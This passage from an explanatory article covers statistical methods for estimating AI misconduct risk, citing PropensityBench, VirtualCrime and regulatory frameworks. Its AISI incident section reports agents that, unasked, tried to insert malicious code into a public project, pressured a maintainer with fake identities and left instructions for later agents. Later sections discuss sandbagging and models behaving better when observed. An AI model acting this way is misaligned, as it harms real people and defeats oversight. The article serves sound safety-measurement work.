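| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
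| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These models are all more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how much a propensity depends on its conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool half as often as o4-mini without pressure, but five times as often under pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues repeated the tests three times, the standard deviation of each model's overall score was at most 1.3 percentage points. That measures how repeatable the score is under one set of conditions, whereas adding pressure raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of harmful tool use by 74 percentage points.

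An analyst can't use any of these rates directly in a threat product, because a single test can give the model more than 150 turns in which to use the harmful tool, and the safe tool fails even in the tests without pressure. The analyst also needs to know how often a real task would block the safe route and leave a harmful one open. If that happened in 1 run out of 10,000, Gemini 2.0 Flash's propensity per run would be between 4 and 78 in a million, depending on the pressure. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and PropensityBench does not estimate how often this happens.

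Asking a model what it would do is much easier than watching it, but the answers may not predict its behavior. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered no in more than 99 percent of scenarios. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives reasons to expect a gap between answers and behavior. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow and then have to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A model working inside a company would find the same news in one email among lunch plans, file listings and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out for itself that the email mattered, and it could act through many tools instead of choosing between two given answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that it is still an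 open empirical question how well answers predict actions.

### Propensity as a position on a scale

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses "propensity" for something other than a frequency. It gives each system a position θ on a scale, for example from reckless to extremely risk-averse, and gives each task a band of positions in which a system is likely to succeed. If the band runs from b₁ to b₂, the probability of success is

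P(success) = A × S(a(θ − b₁)) × S(a(b₂ − θ))

S(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first S lowers the result for a system too far down the scale, and the second does so for one too far up. The number a sets how sharp the band's edges are, and A scales the result so it reaches 1 in the middle of the band.

One task offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system would take the 1 percent chance of $500, and a very cautious one would take the certain $10. The paper puts the band for this task between −3 and 1, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With the paper's method for setting a and A, and a basic sharpness of 1, a system at −1 is certain to succeed. The probability of success falls to 54 percent at 1 and 17 percent at 2.

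Researchers estimate a system's position, θ, by giving it many tasks with known bands and choosing the value that makes its successes and failures most probable. They tested the method on six families of models, after pushing the models toward one end of a scale or the other. Positions estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on others, and predictions that used both capability and propensity were more accurate than those that used only one.

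The bands are uncertain because a language model assigns them. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism, and checked the bands. One model wrote 8,376 tasks, each built to have a particular band, and another judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5 percent of the comparable tasks and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2 percent. If the top of the band in the gambling task were one level lower, at 0 instead of 1, the predicted success of a system at 1 would fall from 54 to 14 percent. Random errors would partly cancel over many tasks, but a consistent bias in the judging model would not.

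To get from θ to a threat product, an analyst would have to apply the formula to the tasks the system will meet in use and average the resulting probabilities of a harmful act. A general trait such as risk aversion would also have to predict the particular act in question, and the battery does not test whether it does.

### Capability when the goal is assigned

Testers can measure a system's capability by giving it the harmful goal directly. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned eight models the role of a criminal with a team of up to four members. The 40 tasks include a prison break, a drug theft and the hijacking of an aircraft. Simulated guards and police try to stop the team, while another AI model judges each action and assigns probabilities to its possible outcomes. Five human players solved 19 of the 40 tasks, with up to three players trying each one.

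For four of the eight models, the average chance that an action would at least partly succeed was above 80 percent. That is the rate for single actions, but the threat product requires the rate at which whole runs, which can take up to 60 turns, complete the crime. The score also depends on the judge, so Tang and colleagues used the median score from four judging models.

The study also measured one propensity, the share of runs in which a model used more force or destruction than its crime required. This can help estimate the harm from an attempt, but not how often a system would start one unprompted, because every model in the study was ordered to commit a crime.

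### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, a test of capability unexpectedly produced data on propensity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running seven models on two simulated computer networks. In each run, AISI gave an agent (a model that can take actions by itself) a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took actions against real people and organizations on the open internet without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*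 (2026), OpenAI reported another case the same day, which an outside testing firm had found.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent. A 95 percent interval for the underlying rate r contains every value for which 10 cases would not be surprising, meaning that 10 lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number:

|10 − 122r| ≤ 1.96 × √(122 × r × (1 − r))

At a rate of 4.5 percent, the expected number is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.3, so 10 is just inside the limit. At 14.4 percent, the expected number is 17.6 and the standard deviation is 3.9, so 10 is again just inside. The interval therefore runs from about 4.5 to 14 percent.

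This calculation treats all 122 runs as independent trials of one system, and they were not. AISI's figures imply the following split between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The rate of 8.2 percent is an average over this mix of models, and a test with more Mythos 5 runs would probably have produced a higher rate. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 3.6 and 18 percent. Tang and colleagues handle a similar problem by resampling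 whole tasks, keeping all runs of a task together. That would not help much here, because AISI used only two networks.

A much larger doubt is whether the test resembled deployment. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. These conditions probably raised the rate, although some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

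An analyst can represent this doubt as another factor:

rate in deployment = rate in the test × transfer factor

Suppose the transfer factor has a median of 1 and a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 10. If the transfer factor and the rate measured in the test are both roughly lognormal, the 90 percent range for the rate in deployment is 0.8 to 86 percent. Sampling error accounts for only about 4 percent of the log-variance, so even ten times as many runs would hardly narrow the range. These assumptions are generous about how well the test predicts behavior in deployment, since a more realistic transfer factor would probably have a median well below 1 and an even wider spread.

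The incident is less informative about capability. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but traced them to a few connected behaviors. Three of these were attempts to get malicious code or instructions accepted by a software project, by individual people, or by other AI systems, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. If the three attempts were independent failures, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the 95 percent upper limit on capability is still 53 percent. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on the alertness of individual people.

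### What a record without misconduct shows

Now suppose that a system completes 1,000 test runs without misconduct, and the company wants to know the chance that it will also complete the next 100,000. If the rate per run is r, the chance of no misconduct in k runs is (1 − r)^k. Bayes' rule then gives

P(none in the next 100,000 | none in 1,000) = E[(1 − r)^101,000] / E[(1 − r)^1,000]

where both averages use the analyst's distribution for r before the test.

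If every rate r from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the average of (1 − r)^k is 1/(k + 1). The answer is the average for k = 101,000 divided by the average for k = 1,000, which is 1,001/101,001, or about 1 percent.

If the rate r was log-uniform from 1 in 100 million to 1, the average of (1 − r)^k is very nearly proportional to ln(100,000,000/k) − 0.577, provided that k is large but well below 100 million. This comes to 10.94 for 1,000 runs and 6.32 for 101,000 runs, about 58 percent as much. A clean record of k runs has the same effect on this average as ruling out every rate above 0.56/k and leaving lower rates untouched. After 1,000 clean runs, about 4.75 orders of magnitude of the range remain. Another 100,000 would leave 2.75, which is again about 58 percent as many.

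If the analyst uses the observed rate of zero as a point estimate, the answer is 1^100,000, or 100 percent.

The same 1,000 runs therefore support answers of 1, 58 and 100 percent. The last is the hardest to defend, since it requires treating a short test as proof that misconduct is impossible. The uniform distribution fits the test result poorly, because it gives a clean record of 1,000 runs only a 1 in 1,001 chance, compared with 59 percent under the log-uniform distribution. An analyst who had considered the two equally likely before the test would now favor the log-uniform one by almost 600 to 1.

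But the 58 percent depends on the lowest rate the analyst allows. With a lower limit of 1 in a million, the answer falls to 29 percent, and with 1 in a trillion it rises to 77 percent. No record of 1,000 runs can settle which limit is right, because a system with either rate would almost certainly produce no misconduct in that many runs.

An upper limit avoids some of this dependence. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 runs would come back clean only 5 percent of the time, so analysts often use 3 divided by the number of clean runs as a 95 percent upper limit. Over the next 100,000 runs, that limit still allows 300 expected cases. The company would need 300,000 clean runs to lower it to one.

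All of this assumes that testers would have noticed any misconduct. AISI's agents were active from July 25, but the institute discovered their behavior only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed. If testers notice only one case in ten, 1,000 clean runs provide no more evidence than 100 fully monitored ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to 3 percent.

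A model's clean record also applies only to that model. AISI says that giving agents open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Counting incidents loses information, because some test prompts that produce no misconduct were more likely to produce it than others. Researchers can instead estimate the probability that the system would misbehave in response to each prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can calculate the probability of a short, specific output without waiting for that output to occur. They then measure how quickly the probabilities rise among the prompts most likely to cause misconduct, and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts.

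Suppose a company tests 10,000 prompts. The worst has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing misconduct, the tenth worst 1 in a million, and the hundredth worst 1 in 10 million. The probability is inversely proportional to the rank, so the probabilities have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will have a 1 in 100 chance.

Adding up the probabilities for the worst 1 percent of prompts gives 0.000052 expected cases in the test. Multiplying this by 1,000, to scale up to 10 million prompts, gives 0.05. But the larger set will also contain prompts worse than any in the test, and including them raises the expected number to 0.12. A heavier tail would widen the gap.

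Researchers can check such a forecast by fitting the pattern to a small sample of prompts and comparing its prediction with the results from a larger sample. A successful check supports the pattern only over the range tested, and only for prompts from the same source. AISI's faulty prompts were a kind of input nobody had meant to include. The method is also hard to apply to agents. An agent can misbehave through thousands of different sequences of actions, so researchers cannot simply calculate the probability of one harmful sentence. If a system misbehaves only in response to a rare signal, and no test prompt comes close to that signal, the forecast would fail completely.

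### Do capability and propensity rise together?

If more capable systems also misbehave more often, multiplying average capability by average propensity underestimates the mean risk. Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's use of harmful tools under pressure with its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that capability and propensity are largely unrelated.

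With only 12 models, that conclusion is weak. The standard 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, which includes fairly strong relationships in both directions. Even the sign is unclear, because the correlation is given as one between capability and propensity in a caption, but between capability and safety in the main text. Comparisons between models from the same developer are also mixed. Llama 3.1 70B used harmful tools less often than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (55 percent against 67 percent), but Gemini 2.5 Pro used them more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (79 percent against 68 percent).

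The LMArena rating also measures general quality, not success at one harmful act. Every model in PropensityBench is given a working harmful tool, so the results cannot show whether the models most inclined to use such tools are also the ones that could do the same harm without them. The results by subject do hint at a link between capability and propensity. The average rate of harmful tool use was 56 percent for cybersecurity and 34 percent for biosecurity. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that heavy training on computer code may help models find harmful shortcuts, though they say the reasons need more research.

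AISI's incident is stronger evidence that capability and propensity can rise together, at least for some acts. A system cannot research a project's maintainers, invent several identities and use them to apply pressure unless it is capable of each step. AISI attributes the behavior to agents that persistently searched for a way to finish a difficult task, and a more capable agent will find more ways, including harmful ones. All of the unsanctioned actions came from two of the seven models. If every run had been equally likely to contain such actions, the chance that all 10 cases would fall in those two models' 78 runs would have been less than 1 percent. The true figure is higher because the runs were not independent, and AISI does not rank the seven models by capability. The incident is therefore a reason to include a positive correlation among the cases an analyst tries, but it does not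 show how large that correlation is.

### When a system recognizes a test

Even if capability and propensity are unrelated across models, the estimates for a single model could err in the same direction. A system that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in use and also deliberately perform worse than it can (sandbagging), which would make both estimates too low.

Suppose a system's true propensity is 1 in 100,000 and its true capability is 0.5. It recognizes 90 percent of tests. In those tests, it never attempts the harmful act unprompted, and it always fails when testers tell it to try. The testers will measure a propensity of 1 in a million and a capability of 0.05. Each estimate is too low by a factor of 10, so their product is too low by a factor of 100. More runs would not correct these figures but would make the testers more confident in them.

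A system that recognizes a test may hide both its capability for misconduct and its propensity for it, so an analyst who suspects this has to adjust both estimates together. Suppose it is equally likely that the system recognizes 90 percent of tests or none. Each estimate then has to be multiplied by either 10 or 1, which averages 5.5. Applying that average to both estimates multiplies their product by about 30. But the same correction applies to both, so the product has to be multiplied by either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. The two estimates have a state-of-knowledge correlation because both depend on how often the system recognizes tests.

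There is some evidence that a model's behavior depends on whether it appears to be observed. One of the six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench is messages suggesting that nobody will review the model's actions and that it is unlikely to be caught. Like the other five, this pressure made models more likely to use the harmful tool.

A test can also overstate propensity, because a system that takes a situation for fiction may do things that it would not do to real people. According to the technical report on AISI's incident, which Willison quotes on his blog, it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real ...". If the agents thought that the maintainers were part of the exercise, the test may have overstated their propensity.

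### How developers and regulators state the risk

Few rules on AI risk call for a single probability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both ask developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, but largely let developers decide what the reports contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for reports on internally used models, which companies often use before any public release.

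The proposed format borrows three headings from criminal investigation. Means is whether the system could do the harm without being detected, motive is whether it is inclined to, and opportunity is whether its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it. These correspond to capability, propensity and the number of chances to act. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, in which a model seems to have an unmonitored chance to misbehave, and records of any misbehavior during normal work. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a system lacks the means to weaken as models improve, and arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run.

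A report in this format argues, without multiplying anything, that the risk is acceptable. Developers should make the case under all three headings, so that it still holds if one part fails. The protection this gives depends on how correlated the failures are. If each of the three arguments has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, all three are wrong 1 time in 1,000. If the arguments on means and motive always fail together, because a system that recognizes tests would invalidate the evidence for both, the figure is 1 in 100.

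Delaney and colleagues also ask developers to state their uncertainty and put bounds on it where possible, because they consider false precision worse than acknowledged uncertainty. For the system with 1,000 clean runs, a developer following this advice would report the observed count of zero with an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, and explain how the tests differed from real use. In its report, AISI gives the counts and the test conditions and declines to estimate a rate for deployment.

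The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and then sorts AI systems into levels that determine whether they are banned, regulated or left alone. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's recent guidelines give a method for calculating risk. Providers of some systems on the Act's high-risk list can avoid that classification by judging that their system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving the method to providers invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks the calculation that puts its system in a lower category.

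A provider can make its product seem safer by choosing which event to report the probability of. Gasiola and colleagues use the example of a 40 percent chance of rain, which is ambiguous until the forecaster says what counts as rain, where and over what period. In the running example, the chance of an incident is 2.3 in a million per run and 56 percent over 10 million runs. Both figures are correct and describe the same system, but the product would seem much safer if the provider reported the first.

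A regulator that accepts ranges faces a similar choice, because it has to say which end counts. In the running example, the estimated chance of at least one incident runs from 0.1 percent to almost 100 percent, which could fit any category. Using the upper end would put many poorly understood systems in the strictest category and give their developers a reason to pay for better measurements, while using the lower end would reward developers for knowing as little as possible.
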